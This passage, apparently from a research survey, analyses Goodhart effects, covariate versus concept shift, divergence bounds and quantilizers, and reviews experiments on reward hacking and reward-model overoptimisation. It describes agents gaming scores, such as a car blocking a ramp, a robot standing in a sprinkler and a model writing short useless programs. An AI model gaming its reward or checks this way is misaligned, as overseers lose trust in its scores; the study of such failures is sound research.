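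The odds form also implies that if a policy changes the overall success rate, P(G|pass) and the likelihood ratio can't both stay the same. Choosing by score preserves P(G|pass), so it has to change the test's error rates. In the first section's 1,000-outcome example, the test passes 2.4% of bad outcomes under the base policy and 69% (182 of 263) under the covariate-shift policy, although a pass still means an 80% chance of success. So a jump in the share of bad outcomes that pass doesn't by itself show that an agent has learned to fool the test.

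### When people respond to being scored

Many scores apply to people, who may change their behaviour once they know what the score rewards. The field of performative prediction studies this and other cases where using a prediction changes the data it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Such changes don't require manipulation. If a navigation system tells enough drivers that a road is the fastest, the road fills up and stops being the fastest.

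*Strategic Classification* (2015) presents an early model of how people respond, a game between an institution that publishes a classifier and people who can spend effort or money to change their features. It treats their responses as gaming, meaning methods that break no rules but give an unintended advantage. Later work also considers beneficial responses. For example, *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) notes that a student may raise a test score by studying and learning the material.

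Whether a response to a policy is gaming or improvement depends on whether the feature people change causes the outcome being predicted. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to pass the filter will become more skilled if contributing makes people better engineers, but not if skilled people simply tend to contribute more. Either case could produce a correlation between contributions and skill in past data. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering the causal structure.

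*Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) works out how each kind of response changes the relationship between features and outcomes. In an invented example, a lender approves applicants whose monthly income is at or above a threshold. One hundred applicants are at the threshold, and 80% of them would repay. Another hundred are just below it, and 40% would repay. The second group then moves up to the threshold.

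If the newcomers only rearranged their paperwork, their chances of repaying haven't changed. The threshold group now has 200 members, of whom 60% would repay. For features that don't affect the outcome, Horowitz and Rosenfeld's formula takes this same average over everyone who ends up at a given value. If income causes repayment and is independent of any hidden causes of repayment, the newcomers become as reliable as the others and the rate stays at 80%. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that this case is pure covariate shift, whatever classifier the lender uses. If people with higher incomes also tend to have, say, wealthier parents, the independence condition fails, and the newcomers may improve without catching up.

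In the standard model of strategic classification, people's outcomes still depend on the features they had before responding to the classifier, but a lender who sees only the altered features faces a different relationship between features and outcomes. Two seemingly conflicting claims can therefore both be true. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) says that strategic classification assumes a stable relationship, referring to the original features, whereas Horowitz and Rosenfeld find that the standard model changes the relationship, referring to the altered ones.

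A score can also lose its old meaning while people improve. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a feature X raises the goal Y, and Y raises a feature Z, with independent noise of equal size at each step. The score is Z, which has no effect on Y. People may still improve if raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising Z alone. Suppose the effort required in their model leads everyone to raise Z by 1 and X by 0.5. Y then rises by 0.5 for everyone. Under the old relationship, a rise of 1 in the score went with an average rise of 2/3 in Y, so the average Y at each score is now lower by 1/6 of a unit, and anyone who relies on the old relationship will overestimate Y.

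A designer can sometimes prevent this by choosing what to measure. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that use only features with a causal effect on the outcome. It assumes that hidden circumstances affect the outcome only when those features fall within a limited range, and that everyone in that range can move past it. Under these assumptions, a lender can set the income threshold so high that anyone above it will repay regardless of circumstances. This threshold looks too strict on past data because it rejects many people who would have repaid. But those people respond by raising their incomes, and the classifier then makes no errors.

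Such improvements may leave the people being scored worse off overall. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested a method that takes causal effects into account, using credit card fraud data with simulated responses and outcomes. It reached 86.6% accuracy, against 78.4% for a method that treated all responses as gaming. It also moved 11.8% of users from a bad outcome to a good one, against 1.6%. But users spent more effort, and their average benefit minus effort was −0.48, against −0.16.

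In all these cases, people change their features. In the first section's hospital and lending examples, the features stay fixed and only the outcomes change. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this outcome performativity. P(G|x) changes in those examples because x doesn't include the follow-up care or the loan.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate how large the resulting error can be when a prediction affects the outcome. Suppose the outcome equals a function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus noise. Someone learns the relationship between features and outcomes while one model is in use, and then another model replaces it. The expected squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Replacing a model with one that makes very similar predictions therefore adds little error, even if predictions strongly affect outcomes.

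### Where Goodhart's four types belong

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart effects into four types by cause, so the types don't exactly match covariate shift and concept shift.

| Type | What happens | What happens to P(G\|M) |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors as well as good outcomes | Stays the same |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches a region unlike the one where the old relationship held | Depends on the case |
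| Causal | Somebody intervenes on the score or on a variable linked to it | Usually changes |
| Adversarial | Another agent with different aims acts on the score | Depends on what the agent does |

The regressional type is the noise effect from the previous section, and it is covariate shift. Causal effects are usually concept shift, though the shift is not always harmful. Among these effects, Manheim and Garrabrant include the case in which somebody sets a shared cause of the score and the goal to a high value. For example, suppose the cause is standard normal, and the score and the goal each equal the cause plus independent standard normal noise. A score of 3 then goes with an average goal value of 1.5. If somebody fixes the cause at 3 for everyone, the average goal value is 3 at every score. The score no longer helps predict who will do better on the goal, but people who score 3 now have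 an average goal value twice as high as the old relationship would predict.

Adversarial effects can work through any of the other types. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. At first, each dead cobra meant one fewer in the wild. Breeders then earned the same reward for captive-bred cobras, which changed the within-score mix.

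Extremal effects can be covariate shift or concept shift, because "region" can refer to scores or to outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose its readings stop at 200 km/h, so every stronger wind also reads 200. If the old data include a few readings of 200, and a windier site produces more of them with the same mix of actual wind speeds, this is covariate shift. The relationship at 200 already differed from the one at lower readings, but people had little data on it. If the new site has much stronger winds, a reading of 200 now stands for a different mix and predicts more damage than before, which is concept shift. If no old reading reached 200, there is no old relationship at that score to compare with.

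Horowitz and Rosenfeld built an example in which optimisation did harm even though the rule linking features to outcomes never changed. Using spam data with simulated responses, they made one feature helpful within the range of the original data and harmful beyond it. A learning method designed as if true outcomes never change pushed people into the harmful range and changed 7.2% of them from positive cases to negative ones. Its accuracy would have been 91.2% had those outcomes stayed fixed, but was actually 84.0%.

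### Does the distinction depend on the description?

One could reasonably object that the difference between covariate shift and concept shift seems to lie in our choice of variables and not in what the agent does. If x is complete and the environment is fixed, concept shift appears only in the coarser score M, as we saw in the first section. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* makes the related point that, strictly speaking, nobody can change a causal diagram by intervening on its variables. An intervention seems to break a link only if the diagram omits something the link depends on.

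*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) supports the premise by considering an unobserved variable U that affects both the features and the outcome. If the distribution of U changes, the distribution of features and the relationship between features and outcome can change, even though both stay the same at each value of U. In the paper's simulated example, the outcome rises with the feature in every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learns a negative relationship. A change in the distribution of U is correctly called covariate shift when U is observed and concept shift when it isn't.

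But the person who relies on a proxy score can't choose the variables. An overseer sees M and has to judge what a score of 0.9 indicates about G, which depends on P(G|M). At the help desk, each kind of repair, fully described, still lasts as long as it always did. But the manager sees only "solved", and the policy has changed the probability that a problem marked "solved" has had a lasting repair.

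The objection still suggests a remedy. If concept shift in M comes from something M leaves out, recording that thing may remove the shift. In Ashton's example, a high reading means an 82% chance of sun if nobody pressed the button and 50% if the dog did. If the record includes both the reading and whether the dog pressed the button, a policy of pressing more often causes only covariate shift. Reddy and colleagues likewise find that even features that don't cause the outcome can improve predictions in new environments if they carry information about a hidden variable.

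This only works if the old data cover the new combinations. If the dog had never touched the barometer, nobody would know the 50% figure. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues face the same problem when treating a model's prediction as one more feature. A deterministic model always gives the same prediction for the same x, so its records can't, in general, show what would have happened to the same person with a different prediction. They propose adding some randomness to the predictions as one solution.

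### Scores that only one policy produces

Comparing P_new(G|m) with P_0(G|m) assumes that both are defined. If the base policy never produces a score of m, P_0(G|m) is undefined, and it makes no sense to ask whether it has changed. This is true even if we know exactly whether each possible outcome meets the goal, because P_0(G|m) is an average over the outcomes the base policy produces at that score, and there are none.

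Chen and Xia (2026) prove a general version of this in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. The usual measure of concept shift averages the difference between the old and new relationships over the new distribution. If the new distribution gives some probability to a region where the old one has none, the old relationship is arbitrary there, and so is the average. For example, suppose 70% of a new policy's outcomes have scores that correspond to an 80% success rate under both the base policy and the new one, while the other 30% have scores that the base policy never produced. The overall success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 86%, and more data from the base policy wouldn't narrow the range. If the two policies share no scores at all, the old relationship puts no limits on the success rate.

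Chen and Xia propose a definition of concept shift that always gives a value. It uses optimal transport, which matches two distributions by moving as little probability as short a distance as possible. Their measure pairs new scores with nearby old ones and compares how often the goal is met within each pair. This helps them bound a model's error on new data, but it doesn't show whether a score has kept its meaning. In the 1,000-outcome example, the covariate-shift policy raises the share of passes from 10% to 91%. The matching therefore pairs an old fail with a new pass for 81% of the outcomes, and the success rates of fails and passes differ by 70 points. Without the smoothing term in Chen and Xia's definition, the concept shift is 0.81 × 0.7, or about 0.57, although a pass and a fail each mean what they did before.

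## What distance from the base policy can guarantee

Telling whether a new policy has changed the conditional relationship often requires facts that nobody has recorded, such as which passing programs have the expected answers hard-coded. It can be easier to measure how far the policy has moved from the base policy. Developers of a language model, for example, can compute the probability of any output before and after training. A limit on this distance also limits how much harm optimisation can do, whichever kind of shift occurs. But the limit on harm is often too loose to be useful at the distances that optimisation normally reaches.

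### Splitting the KL divergence

The probability of an outcome is the probability of its score times the probability of that outcome given the score, so P(x) = P(m) × P(x|m). Taking the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities and averaging it over the new policy's outcomes gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P_new, P_0) = KL(P_new(M), P_0(M)) + sum over m of P_new(m) × KL(P_new(X|m), P_0(X|m))

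The first term measures the change in the distribution of scores, and the second measures the change in the mix within each score. Selection by score leaves the second term at zero, so it reaches any given distribution of scores with the smallest possible KL divergence from the base policy.

The three new policies in the 1,000-outcome example have identical scores, so they differ only in the second term. In these figures, outcomes are grouped into only four kinds (good and bad passes, good and bad fails).

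| Policy | KL from scores (nats) | KL from within-score mix (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: covariate shift | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 | 7.3 |
| Second: harmful concept shift | 1.80 | 1.08 | 2.89 | 33.5 |
| Third: beneficial concept shift | 1.80 | 0.13 | 1.94 | 8.9 |

(The totals are rounded separately.)

The within-score term limits how wrong a forecast based on the old relationship can be. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a KL divergence of K, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most sqrt(K/2). Applying this at each score and averaging shows that the forecast success rate is off by at most the square root of half the within-score term, provided X includes everything relevant to the goal. The limit is 74 percentage points for the second policy, where the forecast is off by 65, and 26 points for the third, where it is off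 by 16.

A developer can use this limit without labelling the new policy's outcomes, by estimating the total KL divergence from the model's probabilities, estimating the first term from the two sets of scores, and subtracting to get the within-score term. However, the limit reaches 100 points when the within-score term is 2 nats, and training often moves the policy much further than that. Later experiments show that training also tends to use more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain in score.

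Changes unrelated to the goal also add to the distance from the base policy. Suppose 1% of answers end by thanking the user before training, and all of them do afterwards. This change alone adds 4.6 nats. If the score ignores the thanks, all 4.6 nats fall in the within-score term, although the answers are no better or worse.

### The chi-squared bound

Chi-squared divergence gives a limit that applies to averages of any quantity, not just probabilities. Let w(x) = P_new(x)/P_0(x), the factor by which the new policy has made an outcome likelier. Under the base policy w averages 1, and its variance is the chi-squared divergence. For any quantity h that depends on the outcome, such as its quality, cost or length,

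E_new[h] − E_0[h] = E_0[(w − 1) × h] = Cov_0(w, h)

A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so

|E_new[h] − E_0[h]| ≤ sqrt(chi-squared × Var_0(h))

The bound holds for both covariate shift and concept shift, but it is weak on its own. In the 1,000-outcome example, the variance of meeting the goal is 0.17 × 0.83, or 0.14. For the covariate-shift policy, the bound allows the success rate to move by 101 percentage points, so it rules out nothing. To guarantee that the success rate won't fall from 17% to below 10%, chi-squared would have to stay under 0.035. Selection by score would reach that limit when it had raised the pass rate from 10% to just under 16%.

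Chi-squared is much more sensitive than KL divergence to outcomes that were rare under the base policy. KL divergence averages the logarithm of w over the new policy's outcomes, while chi-squared averages w itself and subtracts 1. An outcome that has become 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9 in the first average and 1,000 in the second. Kwa and colleagues found that when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise the average score while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Its chi-squared divergence can't do the same if the score's variance under the base policy is finite, because the bound above implies that any policy that raises the average score by d has a chi-squared divergence of at least d²/Var_0(M).

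### Adding what the base policy shows about the score

The bound is more useful if someone has measured how well the score tracks the goal under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use r for the correlation between the score and the true reward under that policy, and they call the score a proxy only if r is positive. They define reward hacking as optimising a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy gets.

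To derive their main theorem, measure the score and the goal in standard deviations from their base averages, and call the results M* and G*. Under the base policy, M* − rG* has mean zero and variance 1 − r². Using it as h in the chi-squared bound and rearranging gives

gain in G* ≥ (gain in M* − sqrt((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy must be better than the base policy. A rise in the score is therefore evidence of real improvement only if it is large compared with the distance moved. When the correlation is stronger, the policy can move further without losing this guarantee.

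In the 1,000-outcome example, r is 0.56, and all three policies raise the pass rate by 2.7 base standard deviations. The theorem guarantees a success rate of at least 48% for the covariate-shift policy, which achieves 74%. The guaranteed rate for the harmful policy is below zero, so the theorem gives no grounds for approving it.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the result by finding the worst case among all true rewards that have the given correlation with the score:

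gain in G* ≥ r × gain in M* − sqrt((1 − r²) × (chi-squared − (gain in M*)²))

The term subtracted from chi-squared is the part of the policy's movement that follows the score, and the known correlation already determines how that part affects the goal. Selecting on a pass/fail score produces no other movement, so the penalty is zero and the guarantee for the first policy rises from 48% to 74%, exactly what it achieves. The two bounds become positive at the same point, so the sharper one guarantees larger improvements, but only for the same policies. Liu and colleagues train agents against the worst-case reward and report better worst-case results than the earlier method in several simulated environments.

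With more than two possible scores, even selection by score can fail the test, and sometimes failure is the correct result. In the earlier example, where most perfect scores are exploits, best-of-5,000 succeeds only 5.5% of the time. If a perfect score counts as 2 and an ordinary pass as 1, best-of-5,000 raises the average score by 6.2 standard deviations, but the penalty in the first bound is about 26, so the selection fails the test.

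Both bounds require that the new policy only visit situations that the base policy sometimes visits, because the correlation places no limit on the true reward elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both the score and the true reward, but no policy has a positive bound, so the bounds can't guarantee an improvement.

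### Why states matter as well as actions

For an agent that acts repeatedly, Laidlaw and colleagues compare policies by the distance between their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The usual penalty for language models compares only the probabilities of actions in the states the agent reaches, so it can miss a large change that builds up from small differences in action. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the base policy stays close to it in actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

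Laidlaw and colleagues' proof that action penalties can fail uses a similar mechanism. Suppose an agent starts in a good state and at each step has a 1% chance of moving permanently to a bad one. A new policy raises that chance to 2%. In the good state, the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is only about 0.004 nats per step. But if each step counts 99% as much as the one before, the share of time spent in the good state falls by a third. A score can correlate with the goal overall and still favour the bad state. The proof shows that for a very broad class of action penalties, there is some problem of this kind in which the penalised score can rise while the true reward falls below the base policy's level.

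The distinction makes no difference when a language model answers a single prompt, since the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. It matters when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its earlier actions affect what it encounters later.

### Results in five settings

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in settings where optimising the score alone does serious damage:

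- In the traffic simulator, where the score is average speed, a self-driving car learns to stop on the motorway's entry ramp, so traffic on the main road flows freely while the cars behind it wait indefinitely.
- In the pandemic simulator, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the score leaves out political costs.
- In the glucose simulator, the score gives priority to saving money on insulin, while the goal is the patient's health.
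- In the language model setting, a small reward model (70 million parameters) provides the score and a much larger one (8 billion) stands in for the goal.
- In a simple grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but it can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The table shows each penalty at the strength that gave the best result.

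| Setting | Base policy | Score alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

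The chi-squared penalty beat the base policy in every setting. The action penalty did about as well as the base policy in the pandemic simulator and slightly worse in the glucose one. The best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states visited, so chi-squared wasn't always the best choice of divergence.

In the language model setting, the KL and chi-squared penalties differ only in the divergence they use, and the main benefit of chi-squared was consistency. When another model compared the trained model's answers with the base model's, the chi-squared versions won between 52% and 54% of the time across the five runs. The KL versions ranged from 12% to 54%, because one run ended in reward hacking. The "true" reward in this setting is a larger reward model, which is itself a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it because they found that it could be hacked too.

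A designer who can't measure the true reward would struggle to reproduce these results, because picking the best penalty strength required knowing it. In the traffic simulator, a chi-squared penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as with no penalty. The theorem gives a recommended strength, the standard deviation of the score times sqrt(1 − r²), and any penalty at least that strong would be safe if optimisation were exact. But in the glucose simulator, the strongest chi-squared penalty tested met this condition and still gave −113.3, well below the base policy. This is probably because Laidlaw and colleagues only approximate the divergence, using a neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and because the policy optimisation is also inexact.

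### Capping how much likelier an outcome can become

A simpler guarantee comes from limiting w directly, so that no outcome becomes more than a fixed number of times likelier than before. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does this. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities, so no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the base policy. This holds however harm is defined, provided it is never negative, so the bound covers harms that nobody has thought to measure.

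In the 1,000-outcome example, 2% of base outcomes are false passes. A 0.1-quantilizer picks only from the passes, 20% of which are false, so it makes false passes exactly ten times as likely. The harmful policy makes them 41.5 times as likely, so a cap of ten on this ratio would rule it out.

A quantilizer selects actions by score, but the same guarantee holds for any policy that stays within the cap, even one that changes the mix of actions at a given score. Capping the policy's probability ratio to the base policy at 1/q also keeps the KL divergence from the base policy at or below log(1/q) and the chi-squared divergence at or below 1/q − 1.

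*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a quantilizer's guarantee depends on costs never being negative. Carey treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part that the designer left out, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under human demonstrations. If the hidden part can only be a loss, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q from it on average. If it can also be an unlimited gain, this guarantee no longer holds, because huge gains might offset huge losses in the demonstrations as a whole while the top-scoring fraction contains only the losses. In that case, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee.

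Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks. The scores were rightward movement for a car that has to reach a finish line, forward lean for a hopping robot, and points in a pinball game where trapping the ball between two bumpers counts as cheating. Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. The trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, since they learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

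According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the caps on successive decisions multiply. If an agent makes five decisions, and each choice can be at most ten times as likely as under the base policy, the whole sequence can be up to 100,000 times as likely. Capping the whole sequence avoids this but leaves the agent much less freedom at each step. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

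### What a limit on distance costs

A policy that improves and one that gets worse can be the same distance from the base policy. Suppose half of the base policy's passes are good. Two new policies have the same pass rate, but all of the first policy's passes are good and all of the second's are bad. The KL divergence on the within-score mix is 0.69 nats per pass for both, and their chi-squared divergences are also equal.

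A penalty on distance therefore discourages beneficial concept shift too. In the 1,000-outcome example, the third policy meets the goal 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the covariate-shift policy. But because the third policy is further from the base policy, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees a rate of only 32% for it, compared with 48% for the covariate-shift policy. Choosing the policy with the higher guarantee would therefore mean choosing the one that meets the goal less often.

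The pandemic results suggest how much improvement can be lost by staying close to the base policy. Training on the goal raised the true reward from −12.26 to −2.65, while training on the score with a chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved about a tenth of that gain. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to the score, which omits political costs, but a policy that stays close to a mediocre base policy also can't improve very much.

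In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the same trade-off for very capable agents. In their model, an agent that fully optimises an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They prove that even with very little information, some objective and some strength of KL penalty would do better than the best policy chosen with no information. The proof doesn't give a way to find that strength without knowing the true reward. They also acknowledge that constraining an agent limits the value it can produce, and they regard avoiding this loss as an open problem.

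A small distance from the base policy can also allow a large increase in expected harm. Suppose a disaster that would cost a million dollars has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy and a one-in-a-thousand chance under the new one, and nothing else changes. The expected cost rises from $1 to $1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats, far less than almost any useful training would need. Chi-squared is about 1, less than a seventh of its value for the harmless covariate-shift policy in the table. Capping the probability ratio between the two policies at ten would keep the expected cost at or below $10, but only if the base risk is one in a million. Checking that would take millions of outcomes sampled from the base policy.

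## Experiments that compare selection, training and prompt revision

We can't tell whether a score still means the same thing just from how far the policy has moved. One way to find out is to have different optimisers raise the same imperfect score in a setting where the true reward is also known. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2022. None of those below compared P(G|M) across optimisers directly, but some of their results still indicate which kind of shift occurred.

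### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the pattern for later work in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

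Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce the gain later. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β for both methods, so they could withstand more optimisation.

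Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n did for a similar result. The divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, while in training it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL divergence is the sum of two parts, one from the change in the distribution of scores and one from the change in the mix of answers at each score. A policy that reaches the same distribution of scores with a larger divergence must therefore have changed the mix of answers at each score more. But this change could be harmless, as in the earlier example of answers that end by thanking the user.

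Training and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, training had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but its gold score later reached a higher peak.

It is tempting to conclude that a given score means about the same under both methods. However, each point on these curves is a pair of averages, and averages can hide the conditional relationship. Suppose that base outcomes scoring 0, 1 and 2 have average true rewards of 0, 1 and 0.5. Here are three possible policies:

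| Policy | Scores | Average score | Average true reward | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 1 | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| B | Half 0, half 2 | 1 | 0.25 | Unchanged |
| C | Always 1, with worse outcomes than before | 1 | 0.25 | Changed |

A and B would appear at different points on the plot even though neither has changed what a score means, and C would appear at the same point as B even though C has changed what a score means.

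Even without the plot, we know that the decline in gold score under best-of-n must be covariate shift, because selection by score preserves the relationship between proxy and gold scores within each prompt. Before selection, the highest-scoring answers to some prompts were already worse than slightly lower-scoring ones, but they were too rare to matter. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline to extremal Goodhart, because optimised answers fall outside the proxy's training distribution.

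The training results are harder to interpret. The early lag could come from a harmful concept shift, in which the model learned to raise its proxy score in ways that didn't raise its gold score. The higher peak could come from a beneficial concept shift. A different spread of scores around the same average could also explain either result.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the selection half of this work on a larger scale in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the best achievable gain grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their simplified theoretical model, if every compared answer is also a candidate for the new prompt, 500 times as many comparisons (300,000 instead of 600) raise the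 upper limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with the ideal KL-regularised policy, which they approximated by reweighting the same 8,192 answers to each prompt. The scaling law fitted both methods almost equally well. Both methods choose answers by score alone, so their agreement doesn't show whether a trained network would preserve the relationship. The paper leaves policy training to future work.

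### Learned verifiers under heavier search

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared two verifiers that chose among randomly generated programs. One ran each program on eight examples and scored it by the share it got right, which was also the true reward. The other predicted this share from the program's length and instructions, without running the program, based on 1,000 labelled random programs for each task.

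Across 60 tasks, a single random program got 7.9% of the examples right on average. With 2,048 programs to choose from, the execution-based verifier's picks got 83% right. The learned verifier's picks improved up to about 512 programs and then got worse, falling to 10.4% at 2,048, which was still slightly better than picking at random.

The same generator produced the programs at every N, and only the verifier's score determined which were selected, so this is covariate shift. The decline means that the programs with the very highest predicted scores were worse than those with slightly lower scores.

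Whether the picks get worse depends on the verifier and the task. In a larger domain with about ten billion possible programs, the picks of a similar simple verifier levelled off, getting 19.1% right with 256 programs and 18.4% with 4,096. The picks of a stronger verifier, built from decision trees, were still improving at 4,096 programs, where they got 36% right.

The overall correlation between score and true reward was a poor guide to these results. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then best-of-n with the learned verifier should achieve a fraction ρ of the gain that a perfect verifier would. The simple verifier in the larger domain had a correlation of about 0.50, but the true reward of its picks was only 32% of what the execution-based verifier achieved. When language models judged Python programs without running them, the correlation was about 0.12 and the corresponding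 figure was 74%. (These percentages include the reward from picking at random, so they flatter judges whose candidates are mostly good already.)

Reddy M and Karmakar also looked for programs that the weaker language-model judge greatly overrated. Among problems where the candidates varied in quality, 13% had at least one candidate that the judge scored at 0.8 or more but whose true reward was 0.2 or less. The model produced these programs in ordinary sampling, without being asked to deceive the judge, so a search for high scores could find them.

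Next, they tested whether updating the learned verifier would help. In each of ten rounds, they sampled 512 programs, ran the 32 with the highest scores, added the results to the verifier's data and refitted it. The true reward of the top pick rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a frozen verifier, it fell from 0.154 to 0.125, which they describe as a slight degradation. But if each round drew a fresh pool from the same generator, the expected reward was the same in every round, so the drop was probably chance.

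Refitting changes P(G|M) by changing M. The programs are the same but get new scores, so a different group of programs now scores 0.9. Anyone who had checked the old scores against the truth would need to repeat the check.

Finally, Reddy M and Karmakar trained a small language model to write Python, using a reward model they had fitted to 1,600 programs from the base model. They trained the language model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table shows averages over the last 25 of 400 training steps, from one run of each kind.

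| Source of the reward | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| Reward model refitted to a language model's judgements | 0.530 | 0.288 |
| Reward model refitted to test results | 0.528 | 0.397 |
| Running the tests on every program | 0.460 | 0.460 |

With the frozen reward model, the true reward first rose to 0.617 and then collapsed as the trained model began to write very short, useless programs. This looks like harmful concept shift. These programs had an average reward-model score of about 0.6 but almost no true reward. That score is not extreme, and a reward model fitted to base programs should be roughly right on average for base programs that score about 0.6. A firmer conclusion would require the true reward of base programs with the same scores, which Reddy M and Karmakar don't report.

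### The same noisy checker for reranking and training

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) used the same faulty checkers for selection and training. The task was grade-school mathematics, and the model was OLMo-2 with one billion parameters. Hou made the faulty checkers from an accurate answer checker, either by reversing a random share of its verdicts or by having it check only the answer's format. For selection, each checker picked one of 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, it supplied the reward for 80 steps of GRPO.

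| Checker | Accuracy with best-of-32 | Share of possible gain kept | Accuracy after training | Share of possible gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 77.2% | 100% | 44.4% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 42.1% and 45.9% | 91% and 106% |
| Format only | 21.3% | about 1% | 26.0% and 22.5% | 30% and 16% |

(The pairs are two training runs. Without optimisation, accuracy was 20.9% on the selection questions and 18.3% on the training study's test questions.)

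Random errors hurt selection because it picks one answer per question, and a wrong answer with a reversed verdict looks the same as a right one. If only one of the 32 answers is right and 10% of verdicts are reversed, about three wrong answers will pass. Even if the right answer passes too, the chance of picking it is only about one in four. In training, the errors fall on different answers each time and largely average out, so a right answer still scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1.

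Hou also argues that GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the drop in this difference from 1 to 0.8. This isn't quite right, because the standard deviation that GRPO divides by includes the noise in the rewards. In a large group where 18% of answers are right, the normalised difference between right and wrong answers is 28% smaller than with an accurate checker. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales its updates, which may offset some of this reduction.

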